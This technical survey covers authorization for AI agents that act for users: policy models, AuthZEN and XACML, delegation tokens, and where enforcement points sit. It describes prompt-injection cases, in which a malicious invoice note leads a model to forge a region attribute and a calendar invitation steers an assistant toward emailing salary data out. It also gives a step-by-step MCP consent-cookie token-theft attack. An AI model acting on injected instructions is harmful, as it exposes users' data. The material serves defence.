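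OpenFGA's *AI Agent Authorization* recommends giving each agent its own identity and binding it to a particular task. It argues that roles can't represent workspaces that share documents with one another unless each resource has its own set of roles. OpenFGA has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is sound for shared documents. It matters less for invoices that are each in one region. Relationship systems can also list everything a requester is allowed to see, so the assistant could get a list of permitted invoices without trying each one.

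A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries permission to use it. The server doesn't need to identify the holder. If the company's server accepted the search handle "qry_7f3a" from anyone who presented it, the handle would be a capability. Capabilities make it easy to give a helper program very little access. An assistant with references to 20 invoices can't read any others, even if it follows a malicious instruction. But someone has to choose the references, and the assistant would need another one if it discovered an older invoice halfway through the task. It's also hard to work out later who can reach an invoice, since holders can pass references on.

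| Request | Roles | Relationships | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern invoice | Permit, through a role for the region | Permit, through the task's link to the region | Permit, if the assistant has a reference |
| Southern invoice | Permit, if Dana also has the southern role | Deny, because the task has no link to the south | Deny, because the assistant has no reference |
| Bank details | Needs a second role for each region | Needs a separate relation for the field | Needs a reference to a version without the field |
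| Minute 30 | Permit, until someone removes the role | Permit, until someone deletes the link | Permit, until the reference expires or the server cancels it |
| No region label | Depends on how the role identifies its invoices | Deny, because no link leads to the invoice | Deny, if the issuer left it out |

The minute-30 request is awkward for all three models in their basic form because someone has to withdraw a permission when the task ends. With a rule that checks the task's status, nobody has to withdraw the permission, but a program must still mark the task as closed. Real systems often mix models. For example, Cedar's "principal in Team" condition works much like a role, and relationship systems can attach conditions to their links.

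### AuthZEN and XACML 4.0

A company has to connect its enforcement points to its decision point, and products have traditionally used their own formats for this. *Authorization API 1.0*, written by Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale for the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group, defines a common format. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context, and the decision point replies with true or false. The specification doesn't prescribe a policy language, so a decision point could use Cedar, XACML or stored relationships behind the same interface.

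An action can have its own properties. In one of the specification's examples, a request to extend a library loan includes a period of two weeks. Hu and colleagues had given operations no attributes, treating each as one value from a fixed set, such as "read" or "delete". The newer approach is more useful for an agent's tool calls, because a rule about payments needs the amount.

The interface also allows several authorization questions in one message. If a tool call fetches ten invoices, the enforcement point can specify Dana, the action and the context once and then list the ten invoices. If two of them are southern, the reply contains true for eight invoices and false for the other two, which the enforcement point can drop. At ten operations per message, checking all 400 of Dana's operations would take 40 messages. An enforcement point can instead have the decision point stop at the first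 denial, which suits a call that should either succeed completely or fail.

AuthZEN is less strict than XACML about redaction. A true answer may include a context with an instruction such as "remove the bank details". If the enforcement point doesn't understand the instruction, Gazitt and colleagues say it "MAY choose to reject the decision". It may also release the invoice with the bank details included, which XACML forbids. Until both sides support a stricter rule, asking separately about access to the field is safer than relying on an instruction.

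The OpenID Foundation approved the interface in January 2026. Its *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) records 81 votes in favour, one objection and 25 abstentions, and explains that a final specification isn't subject to further revision. Several additions are still working drafts, according to the specifications page of the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group*. One would require enforcement points to perform every obligation that comes with a decision. Another translates Model Context Protocol messages into AuthZEN requests, so that a gateway can apply rules to a tool call's arguments. A third covers denials that someone could lift by approving an access request. If the assistant needed a southern invoice after all, the enforcement point could submit such a request, and after approval the decision point would evaluate the call again. Logius' *NLgov Profile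 for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0* is the Dutch government's own version of the interface, adapted from an earlier draft.

XACML is changing more slowly, and version 3.0, from 2013, is still the approved standard. Legg and Dangerville's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) is a committee draft dated 18 February. It moves the underlying model into ACAL and keeps XACML as the way to write that model in XML, a text format. There was a motion in the OASIS committee to hold a 30-day public review of the drafts, which include a version in JSON, a less verbose format that most web software now uses.

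### Attributes at login, roles at every call

A company can apply any of these models once per session or once per operation. Attributes can also be used in a single decision made before any request, as with an access control list, which names the people who may open an object. Hu and colleagues describe the object's owner considering the person, the object and the circumstances, and then adding the person to the list. The entry stays there until someone reviews it, so people tend to accumulate permissions.

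The IETF draft *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026) uses a modern decision point in the same way. The authorization server acts as an enforcement point and consults the decision point when a program requests a token. For Dana, this happens at minute zero. The decision point can confirm that she works in finance and may see the northern region, and the authorization server can refuse the token or narrow it. But the task won't close for another 12 minutes and the assistant hasn't chosen any invoices yet, so the decision point has *s* and some of *e*, but no particular *o* whose region label it could compare.

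The company could instead check a role on all 400 operations. If Dana moved to another department at minute 3 and the role directory was up to date, the next check would stop the assistant. But the server would permit every southern invoice, because the finance analyst role covers all of them. Hu and colleagues write that under ABAC, decisions can change from one request to the next when attribute values change, but this is true only if the system reevaluates the policy for each request.

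### Missing, wrong and invented attributes

An attribute-based decision can only be as good as its attributes. A missing label is the easiest problem to handle, but the result depends on how the author writes the rule. Suppose the company had used a broad permission and a prohibition:

```
permit (
    principal in Team::"finance",
    action == Action::"readInvoice",
    resource is Invoice
);

forbid (
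    principal,
    action == Action::"readInvoice",
    resource is Invoice
)
when { resource.region != context.task.region };
```

This prohibition stops the assistant from reading invoices labelled with a region other than the north, but not invoices with no region. If the region is missing, the comparison causes an error. Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error, so the broad permission still applies and the assistant gets the invoice. Under the earlier policy, a missing region led to a denial because the region was a condition of the permission. In XACML, a rule with an error returns Indeterminate, and the combining algorithm determines whether that blocks access.

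Cedar offers two defences. Before using policies, developers can check them against a schema, which describes the attributes each kind of object has. With each decision, Cedar also lists any policies that failed with an error, so an operator who monitors these errors can find the unlabelled invoices.

Denying access to unlabelled data also has a drawback. If 20 of the 400 invoices that Dana's assistant needs have no label, her summary will leave them out. A company that gets many complaints of this kind would do better to label invoices when it creates them than to add a rule that lets unlabelled ones through. Hu and colleagues say that organisations need mechanisms to ensure that data is labelled when it is created, and they mention automated scanning as one way to assign labels.

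Wrong labels are harder to catch. If someone has labelled a southern invoice "north", the policy permits access to it and nothing in the decision looks unusual. Different departments or organisations may also use different words for the same thing. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one organisation's "Job Lead" must be mapped to another's "Task Lead" before a shared policy can work. They suggest making an authority responsible for each attribute, such as the personnel department for names and the security department for clearances. A policy can also use information about the attribute itself, such as how recently somebody checked it. A digital signature can reveal whether someone has altered a label, but it will still be valid if the label was wrong when it was signed.

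An agent adds another problem, because a model can write attributes into its own requests. Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision points keep no data of their own and rely on the enforcement point to send every relevant attribute. For example, the invoice tool might take a number, a region and a purpose as arguments. After reading a malicious note, the model requests invoice 2210, which is southern, but gives the region as "north" and the purpose as "overdue summary". If the enforcement point copies these values into its request, the policy will permit the call based on attributes the model supplied.

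The enforcement point should take only the invoice number from the model, look up the region in the invoicing database, and get the purpose from the task record. XACML helps because a policy can specify which issuer an attribute must come from. Surapani and colleagues propose that the decision also consider where the content behind a call came from, so that an instruction in an invoice can't carry the same authority as one from Dana.

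If a model wrote "region: north" in the task record after reading Dana's sentence, it could have misunderstood her. This is still less risky than trusting each call, because the model writes the record only once, before it has read any invoices. The application could also show Dana the region and let her correct it. A purpose such as "overdue summary" remains hard to test, because the policy can confirm that it is the task's purpose but not that the assistant needs invoice 1041 for the summary.

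Policies can also become too complicated for anyone to review. A policy that uses 20 yes-or-no attributes has more than a million possible input combinations, and several departments may each maintain part of it. Legg and Dangerville argue that when a company configures each enforcement point separately, it is practically impossible to see all the safeguards together. A common policy language puts the rules into one form, but someone still has to understand what they permit in combination.

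Automated analysis can do part of this work, and AWS's *Cedar overview* lists it among the language's features. An analysis tool translates policies into logical formulas, and a solver then searches for a request that would break a stated requirement. Before changing Dana's policy, an administrator could check whether the new version permits anything that the old one denied. The answer would cover every possible request instead of a few test cases. By contrast, AWS's proof about the decision engine shows that Cedar combines policies correctly, whether or not the policies are any good. The administrator still has to state the right requirement, and the analysis assumes the labels are correct. It could prove that no finance analyst can read the bank details field unless she is also on the payments team, but it would not detect an account number in the notes field of invoice 1041.

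## Whose authority a request carries when an agent acts for a person

The policies for Dana's task treated every request as hers, but the invoicing service can identify the requester only from the credential sent with the request. That credential may identify Dana, her assistant, both or neither.

### What the data service receives

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant uses Dana's own token or logs in with her password. The service receives only Dana's name and logs each invoice as if she had opened it herself. It can't apply a rule about AI assistants, and an administrator can't block the assistant without also blocking Dana. South calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with delegated authority, in which the agent proves what the user delegated and stays identifiable as a separate party. A token from the consent page is somewhat better because it can include an identifier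 for the application, though this helps only if the service reads it.

Many companies use a shared service account instead. The company's MCP server logs in to the invoicing service as, say, "finance-mcp", whichever user makes the request. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the systems behind an MCP server then authorize requests "based solely on the MCP server's identity". The account needs every permission that any of its users needs, so the MCP server has to enforce each user's access limits itself.

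The third arrangement gives the agent its own identity and proof that Dana delegated authority to it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype in which the agent presents one proof that it is running the registered program and another of what the user permits. Most companies would accept something simpler, a signed token that names both the user and the agent.

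| Arrangement | Identity that reaches the invoicing service | Permissions the service can check |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed token | Dana | Dana's |
| Shared account | "finance-mcp" | The account's |
| Own identity with proof of delegation | Dana and the assistant | Both, and the task's if the token describes it |

### The intersection rule

When the service has both names, it can apply a simple rule. Let *U* be the set of operations the user may perform, *A* the set the agent may perform and *T* the set the task calls for. The service should permit an operation *x* only if

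*x* ∈ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Surapani and colleagues keep *U* and *A* separate because a user may ask for something that the organisation running the agent prohibits, and the organisation may give the agent tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use.

Suppose a northern customer explains a late payment with a doctor's note attached to the invoice. Dana may read the note, but the company doesn't let AI assistants read health information. If the assistant uses Dana's token, the service releases the note, because the request carries only her name and she is allowed to see it.

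The opposite can happen with bank details. An administrator has given the assistant permission to read them because the payments team also uses it. Dana isn't on that team, but if her request arrives under a shared account with the assistant's permissions, the service releases the bank details and Dana gets them in her summary.

| Operation | Dana | Assistant | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
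| Read a northern invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permit |
| Read the doctor's note | Yes | No | Yes | Deny |
| Read bank details on a northern invoice | No | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Read a southern invoice | Yes | Yes | No | Deny |

*Bounded Agents* (2026) builds part of this rule into its design. Whoever starts the session declares the task's objective, resources and actions, and the system rejects the declaration if it goes beyond the existing permissions. The agent can't change the declaration afterwards. Of the design's three modes, only the strict one enforces the intersection, by denying operations outside the task. The other two permit these operations and log them.

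The rule assumes one user. An agent in a team's chat channel may work for several people with different permissions, and South found no popular protocol that supports this. The safe choice is to give the agent only the permissions that everyone shares, but if one member may see only invoices from the north and another only those from the south, the agent can't read any invoices.

### The confused deputy

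In 1988, Norman Hardy described a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no right to change the billing records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler opened the file with its own permission and overwrote the bills.

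Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the operator and the user and could not specify which it was using when it opened the file. He preferred capabilities, which would have required the user to pass a reference that carried permission to write to the file. The user had no such reference for the billing records.

An MCP server with a shared account can easily become a confused deputy. If a warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see invoices asks the server for invoice 1041, the invoicing service checks only the shared account, "finance-mcp", and sends the invoice. The agent can also be a confused deputy, since an instruction hidden in an invoice may lead it to use Dana's authority for somebody else.

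Model Context Protocol warns of a version of this attack that exploits the consent page. Suppose an MCP server connects users to an outside accounting service, where it is registered under a fixed client identifier. The server also lets any MCP client register with it automatically.

1. Dana approves the connection, and the accounting service stores a cookie in her browser that records her consent for the fixed identifier.
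2. An attacker registers his own client with the MCP server, gives a return address he controls, and sends Dana a link.
3. Dana clicks it. The accounting service finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
4. The MCP server sends its one-time code to the attacker's address, and he exchanges it for a token that lets him act as Dana.

The accounting service has treated Dana's consent to one client as consent to every client behind the same identifier. To prevent this, the MCP server must keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and ask the user for consent before it forwards a new client's request. Its consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the return address.

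### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

The Model Context Protocol forbids an MCP server from forwarding Dana's token to the accounting service. A developer might try this to avoid the shared account, since the accounting service would at least receive her name. The server must instead use a separate token issued by the accounting service's authorization server.

One reason is that each token is meant for a particular destination. If services accept each other's tokens, a thief who steals one from the weakest service can use it at all the others. Passthrough also weakens controls such as rate limits, which may depend on whom a token was issued to. The accounting service's log may attribute the request to the wrong party because nothing in the request shows that an MCP server forwarded it. The accounting service may also rely on the MCP server to have checked the token, when neither of them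 has.

The ban doesn't specify what the separate token should contain. A token for "finance-mcp" satisfies the rule, but the system receiving it again can't tell that the request is for Dana. In October 2025, South noted that MCP hadn't fully standardised how a server authenticates to the systems behind it, and that developers often wrote their own solutions.

### Servers that can't tell callers apart

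Huang and colleagues studied what they call caller identity confusion, in which an MCP server keeps an authorization and reuses it for whoever calls next. If Dana's server worked this way, a stranger who could connect to it at minute 30 could read northern invoices using her approval, without stealing a token or tricking anyone.

The team collected 6,137 MCP servers written in Python or JavaScript. Their analysis tool traced the code from each incoming tool call to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for an authorization check along the way. If the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, they called the tool to see whether the call succeeded. They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure.

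That figure includes servers with no authorization at all, so it isn't the share of servers that reuse one person's approval for another. The paper's breakdown lists 1,279 cases with no check, 242 that checked once and cached the result, and 1,639 that checked at runtime but relied on state in memory or on partial checks. These add up to 3,160 insecure cases out of 5,714, which doesn't match the headline figure, so they are useful only as rough proportions. Plain caching accounts for about 4% of the 5,714 cases. State kept in memory can also cause a server to reuse one person's approval for another, but the breakdown doesn't show how often it does.

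The study also analysed published code, not companies' deployments. A server that one person runs on her own laptop may have only one caller. The danger is clear with some servers for Slack, the workplace chat service, which log in with a powerful token when they start and use it for every tool call. Anyone who can reach such a server can read or post messages, and Slack can't distinguish them from the legitimate user.

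Huang and colleagues blame the way developers implement servers, not the MCP specification. The check on each call has to confirm that the caller may perform that particular operation. Confirming only that somebody has authorized the server doesn't help, even if it's done on every call.

### Fields that carry delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), also known as RFC 8693, defines a standard way for one token to identify both a person and the program acting for them. The program exchanges one token for another at an authorization server. Its request includes a "subject_token" for the person whose authority it will use and, optionally, an "actor_token" for the program that will act. The request can also specify where the new token will be used and limit its scope. If Dana's assistant is acting for her, "sub" in the new token identifies Dana and "act", the actor claim, identifies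 the assistant. Dana's original token can include a "may_act" claim that lists who may act for her, which the authorization server can use to refuse anyone else.

Jones and colleagues cover impersonation as well as delegation. In an impersonation exchange, the new token has no actor claim and so no longer identifies the agent. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor that advertises token exchange which kind it performs. Even with delegation, products may fill in the fields differently. In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of tokens, or to mark whether an actor is an AI agent or some other program, and proposes one.

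Rich authorization requests, defined in RFC 9396, deal with what the agent may do. The client sends an "authorization_details" list, and each entry has a mandatory "type" plus whatever fields the service defines for that type. For Dana's task, the list could be:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "region": "north"
}]
```

Unlike an ordinary scope, this entry specifies the region. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that every value has to be known at the time of the grant, so a task with many steps would need a separate approval for each call. The objection holds for a request such as "pay a quarter of my balance", where the amount depends on a later lookup, but it is too strong for Dana's task, because the region is known from the start and one entry covers all 400 operations.

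Transaction tokens are for requests that pass through several services inside one organisation. When Dana's request arrives, a gateway exchanges her access token for a short-lived one that contains a transaction identifier ("txn"), Dana's identifier ("sub") and signed details of the original request. The internal services pass this token along instead of her access token. A compromised service can't change invoice 1041 to 2210 in the signed details without invalidating the signature.

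With attenuable tokens, the holder can narrow a grant without going back to the authorization server. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this by adding conditions called caveats, such as "region = north". The server creates a macaroon with a secret key *k* and an identifier *id*, and computes a signature *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*), where HMAC is a function that produces a keyed fingerprint of a message. Each new caveat *c*ᵢ changes the signature:

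*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

The holder has only the latest signature and can use it to add another caveat, but can't work backwards to remove one. The server has *k*, so it can recompute the chain, and it accepts the macaroon only if the signature matches and every caveat is true. A caveat doesn't have to identify who added it, so a macaroon can narrow the assistant's access without recording which agent passed it on.

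Prakash (2026) proposed invocation-bound capability tokens, which record identity along with the narrowed permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes two formats: a compact signed token for a single delegation and a chain of signed blocks for several. Holders can add to the chain but cannot remove anything from it. In Prakash's tests, verification took 0.049 milliseconds and the system rejected all 600 attacks.

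Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) argue in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that none of these tokens replaces the decision about a particular request. A genuine token for northern invoices doesn't show that Dana's task is still open.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | User and actor in one token | Proposed Standard, January 2020 |
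| Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) | Structured details of the permission | Proposed Standard, May 2023 |
| Transaction tokens | Fixed details of one request across internal services | IETF draft, with no RFC number as of April 2026 |
| McGuinness's actor profile | Consistent actor fields | Individual draft from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Macaroons | Caveats that a holder can add but not remove | Research design from 2014, not an IETF standard |
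| Invocation-bound tokens | Identity and narrowing in one chain | Proposal from 2026 |

"Proposed Standard" is a formal IETF category for published specifications, and many widely used internet protocols never move beyond it. An individual draft is one author's proposal, which the IETF hasn't endorsed.

### From Dana to the assistant to a helper

Suppose the assistant gives ten invoices to a second agent, which works out how much each customer owes after credit notes. Each grant in the chain should be no larger than the one before it:

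*P*(helper) ⊆ *P*(assistant) ⊆ *P*(Dana)

| Holder | Data | Actions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | All invoices in her regions | Read invoices and send mail | As long as she has the job |
| Assistant | Northern invoices | Read | 15 minutes at most |
| Helper | Ten named northern invoices, without attachments | Read | 2 minutes |

The first hop removes the mail permission, the other regions and most of the duration from Dana's authority. The second hop removes access to every invoice except the ten the helper needs.

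With token exchange, the assistant presents its own token as the subject token and the helper's as the actor token. The authorization server might then issue a token containing these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "invoice-service",
  "act": {
    "sub": "credit-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-assistant" }
  },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
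    "invoices": ["1041", "1042", "..."]
  }]
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the helper, which is making the request, and the inner one identifies the assistant that delegated to it. RFC 8693 requires the invoicing service to base its access decision on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. If the company bars the assistant from reading doctors' notes but has no such rule for the helper, the service won't apply that restriction to the helper's request, so the authorization server has to apply it when it issues the helper's token.

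Token exchange doesn't guarantee a narrower grant. The authorization server's policy determines the new scope, and a poorly written policy could give the helper all of Dana's access. The assistant can add restrictions to a macaroon but not remove them, and it can also pass the macaroon on unchanged. South lists agents that spawn further agents among the unsolved problems, because the resulting chains have no clear mechanism for narrowing scope.

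### Turning a sentence into a grant

Someone or something has to determine *T*, the set of operations the task requires. Dana gave the assistant one sentence, and researchers disagree about whether software can turn such a sentence into a grant that a machine can check.

The most detailed proposal is PAuth, by Sharma and colleagues. The user signs the text of the task instead of approving a consent page, and each service involved receives a copy. A language model at the service translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts a "natural-language slice", a description of the call that the service should expect, and compiles it into rules. Checking the calls does not involve a language model.

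In the main example, a user asks an agent to check her Citi card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. Chase can't know the amount in advance, so its slice contains a formula, the Citi balance divided by four. When the agent looks up the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that records where the number came from. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If a compromised agent tries to pay $301, or to send $300 to someone else, Chase asks the user.

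The team tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It let 71 of the tasks run without interrupting the user, and all 100 after the team reworded the vague ones. Translating each task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model.

One original task was to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack. The rewritten version gave her name and email address and specified the channels "general" and "random". A person had therefore done the hard part of the task, deciding which channels were necessary, before the test began. The results show that PAuth can enforce a precise task very well, but they provide little evidence about how to get a precise task from an ordinary request.

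PAuth would probably have trouble with Dana's request. Its restricted language has no loops, so the model must write out each repeated step, but nobody knows at the start how many invoices are overdue. If an older invoice's number appears only in the text of a credit note, PAuth can't predict it and would ask Dana. Every participating service also has to read her task, and she may not want an outside supplier to see it.

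Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because under OAuth even a clear task, such as sending Bob exactly $100, requires a scope that allows transfers of any amount to anyone. They suggest that the agent restate its interpretation and let the user confirm it. They also argue that a mistranslation will nearly always block a legitimate call, since a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This argument is convincing for account numbers but less so for Dana's case, because a model that misread "northern region" as "all regions" would produce a rule that permits thousands of extra invoices.

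*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects more generally to translating a request into a formal policy. A policy that comes from an unvalidated model is not guaranteed to be correct, and there is no direct way to check that it matches the request, because the request can be ambiguous at every level. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit, acceptable airports or who may see the traveller's identity documents, so a translator would have to invent them.

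*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) goes further and calls verified intent a category error, because software can verify that a call follows a rule but can only estimate what a person meant. It recommends that systems report the two separately, with a pass or fail for the rule and an explicitly uncertain score for the intent. It criticises Mastercard and Google's "Verifiable Intent" standard for blurring the two. By this argument, PAuth verifies that calls match a translation of Dana's sentence, but not that the translation matches what she wanted.

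Some evidence suggests that translation errors are hard to find. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports on earlier work in which researchers planted errors in correct policies and ran five tests on them. The tests caught 9.2% of the errors. Those policies came from organisations' written rules, which are longer than a single request, so the figure may not apply to tasks like Dana's.

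Other proposals give the model less to do. In *Trident* (2026), people write policy templates in advance, and the model can select and narrow them but can't write or widen them. If a user says "at most $2,500", the model can lower a template's payment limit to that amount. *Intent Contracts* (2026) treats the agent's stated intent as a claim to check before execution. By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can compute the permissions for an agent's task because the task arrives as text. It argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could set up new permissions for every task a person does. This is a good argument that permissions for each task are practical, but it doesn't show that the computed permissions are right.

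The intersection rule limits how much depends on the answer. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* makes a similar distinction between two guarantees. Its system never exceeds the existing permissions, whatever the model does, but it keeps a call within the user's request only if the derived statement of intent is sound. In terms of the sets above, if a model produces a wrong task *T*′ instead of *T*, then

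*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*′ ⊆ *U* ∩ *A*

If the model misreads "northern", the assistant may open southern invoices that Dana could have opened herself, but it can't read bank details or the doctor's note. A company can probably accept that risk when the task is only a summary. But if *U* and *A* both include payments of up to $50,000, a misread sentence could cost that much, so Dana should confirm the recipient and amount herself.

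## Where the check is enforced, from the agent to the database row

The intersection rule protects invoice 1041 only if some component applies it before the invoice reaches the assistant. Dana's request passes through several pieces of software between the model and the stored invoice, and the company can put an enforcement point in any of them. Surapani and colleagues compare the options and describe a recurring trade-off. An enforcement point near the model has more information about the task, while one near the data gives firmer control because fewer requests can bypass it.

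### Six places to stop a request

A guard beside the model checks each tool call as the model writes it. The guard receives the tool's name and arguments, and the application can also pass it Dana's request. It doesn't receive the invoice, so it would have to look up number 2210 to determine that it is southern. It also misses calls that bypass it, such as those a helper agent makes directly to the invoicing service.

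The model's own judgement can't replace this guard. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, models tended to request restricted data without recognising that they needed permission. When the researchers told them what to check, the models looked up the relevant facts themselves and succeeded on 97.2% to 100% of the tasks with restricted reads.

The agent's runtime is the software that sends out the agent's tool calls and returns the results. A guard there has access to Dana's request, the earlier calls and any helpers the runtime has started, so it can refuse call 20 because of something that call 19 returned. It covers only calls made through its own framework, so it misses requests from a developer's script that uses the same token outside the runtime. Companies often also run agents in a sandbox, which limits their access to files and the network but can't check whether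 Dana asked for an email.

A wrapper around a tool checks the arguments just before the tool runs. It might accept only "north" as the region or refuse outside email addresses. Surapani and colleagues suggest that a database tool should distinguish between ordinary reads, totals and reads of sensitive columns. The wrapper's checks assume that the tool does what it is supposed to do with its arguments. If a new version of the invoice tool starts returning attachments, the wrapper will keep approving the same calls. Programs that reach the invoicing service without this tool also bypass the wrapper.

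A gateway receives traffic for several servers and can apply one policy to all of them. Since July 2026, MCP has required headers that give the method and tool name, so a gateway can filter requests without reading their bodies. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) warns that the client writes these headers. It recommends checking the real arguments inside the tool and using the headers only for coarse filtering. If a header names the invoice tool and the body calls the mail tool, the server must reject the request, and Nwodo and Garg would also treat the mismatch as a security event. Even a gateway that reads the body may not have Dana's original request, and it misses requests that reach a server by another address. In Nwodo and Garg's composite example of a large company, one product has about seven endpoints for testing and production.

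The data service, here the invoicing system, records which region invoice 1041 belongs to and whether it is part of a lawsuit. Every request through its programming interface has to pass its checks, whether an agent, a script or a person sent it. But the service can't apply Dana's limits if the request arrives under the shared account "finance-mcp". A reporting tool that reads the underlying database directly bypasses these checks.

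The database can apply a rule to every row, however the query reaches it. It can check the row's contents and the account making the query, but it usually has no information about the task. Its rules don't apply to exempt accounts or to anyone reading a copy of the data, such as a backup, a spreadsheet export or a search index.

### The calendar invitation

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an invented case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system gives the assistant permission to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. After reading it, the assistant proposes calling the personnel system for the salary and then emailing it to that address.

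An enforcement point with all the facts denies both calls. The user delegated neither of them, and both originate in text from an untrusted source. It doesn't have to recognise the sentence as an attack. With fewer facts, the decision about the email changes:

| Enforcement point | What it knows about the email | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guard beside the model | The tool and arguments | Can block it, but doesn't know the arguments came from the invitation unless another component supplies that |
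| Runtime | The user's request and where the arguments came from | Denies it because it is outside the task and an untrusted source prompted it |
| Tool wrapper | The recipient | Can block all outside recipients, but can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted |
| Gateway at the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | Must deny every outside email or allow this one |
| Email service | The operation and the credential | Can refuse a call that went around the runtime, if its own rules forbid the email |

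This table omits the database because its check would have come earlier, at the salary request, and might well have allowed it. Employees can usually see their own salary, so a rule about who may read which row would not normally block that request.

The example is also easier for simple checks than many real tasks would be. Summarising meetings requires no email, so a list of permitted tools is enough to stop the message. If the user had asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, sending mail to an outsider would be part of the task. The decision at the enforcement point would then depend on where the salary request came from, which requires tracking untrusted content through the task.

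Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs several enforcement points, with the runtime judging whether a call fits the task and the service refusing calls that bypass the runtime. After a denial, the user can approve the call once, narrow it or confirm the refusal.

### Ratings for MCP and Amazon Bedrock Agents

The same review rates two arrangements that a company can deploy today: an MCP server with OAuth 2.1 inside a single organisation, and Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform for running agents. For runtime enforcement, meaning an independent control that can deny or change a call before it takes effect, both get "substantial", the second-highest of four grades (complete, substantial, partial and none).

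They get this grade for different reasons. The MCP server validates the token and its scopes on every request, but the protocol doesn't supply a policy on arguments or the sequence of calls. In Bedrock Agents, AWS's permission system checks every call by action and resource, but the agent runs under a service role that doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. As described, neither would stop Dana's assistant from reading a southern invoice, because neither the scope nor the role distinguishes between regions.

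Surapani and colleagues based these grades on specifications and platform documentation, so the grades reflect how the products should behave, not the results of an attack. They gave "none" to a hypothetical workflow between two organisations in which each enforces its own rules and the two share no decision. For the two available products, they recommend adding an independent enforcement point that can interpret a call's arguments and take earlier calls into account.

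### Field permissions in the data service

A data service can control access to parts of a record as well as whole records. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) proposes three checks for an agent that queries business data: whether the user may access a given customer or other entity, whether she may use a given area of the business's data, and which fields to mask. The checks should run outside the model and before the query. A clarifying question can also disclose information. If Dana asks about "Meridian" and two customers have that name, the assistant shouldn't offer her a choice that includes a customer she isn't allowed to know about.

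In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*, Kim and Kim (2026) built and tested a website where users choose which of their personal details each agent may read. The user first assigns the agent a trust level, and an authorization server issues a session key. To log in, the agent combines the key with a random 32-digit number from the website and returns a keyed fingerprint of the result. The website authenticates the agent once per session but checks each data request against the user's settings.

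In the field-level test, a low-trust agent requested the user's email address and phone number. The website returned the email address but refused the phone number with a 403 error. Kim and Kim ran five trials for each condition and trust level, and every trial had the expected result. The authorization server also refused repeated requests for the same key, and sessions ended when they should have.

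The website's checks worked in the trials, but the trials were fairly easy to pass. Kim and Kim used one model, gpt-oss-20b, and ran the agent, website and authorization server on one host. The only critical task was a mock purchase, and none of the reported tests gave the agent a malicious instruction. The paper leaves formal verification for future work. Successful runs averaged between 127 and 140 seconds, but this includes the model's inference time, so it doesn't show how long a field check takes. The field permissions only control disclosure, so they don't limit what a high-trust agent buys once it has the card number.

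### Row-level and column-level security

Row-level security enforces access rules inside the database. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) describes how PostgreSQL and SQL Server support it. An administrator stores users, roles and permissions in ordinary tables and attaches a rule to the table that needs protection. When somebody queries that table, the database checks the permission tables and returns only the rows the rule allows.

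Suppose the company keeps a table that lists each employee's regions. In PostgreSQL, Dana's rule could be:

```
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_regions ON invoices FOR SELECT
USING (region IN (
  SELECT region FROM user_regions
  WHERE user_name = current_setting('app.user_name', true)
));
```

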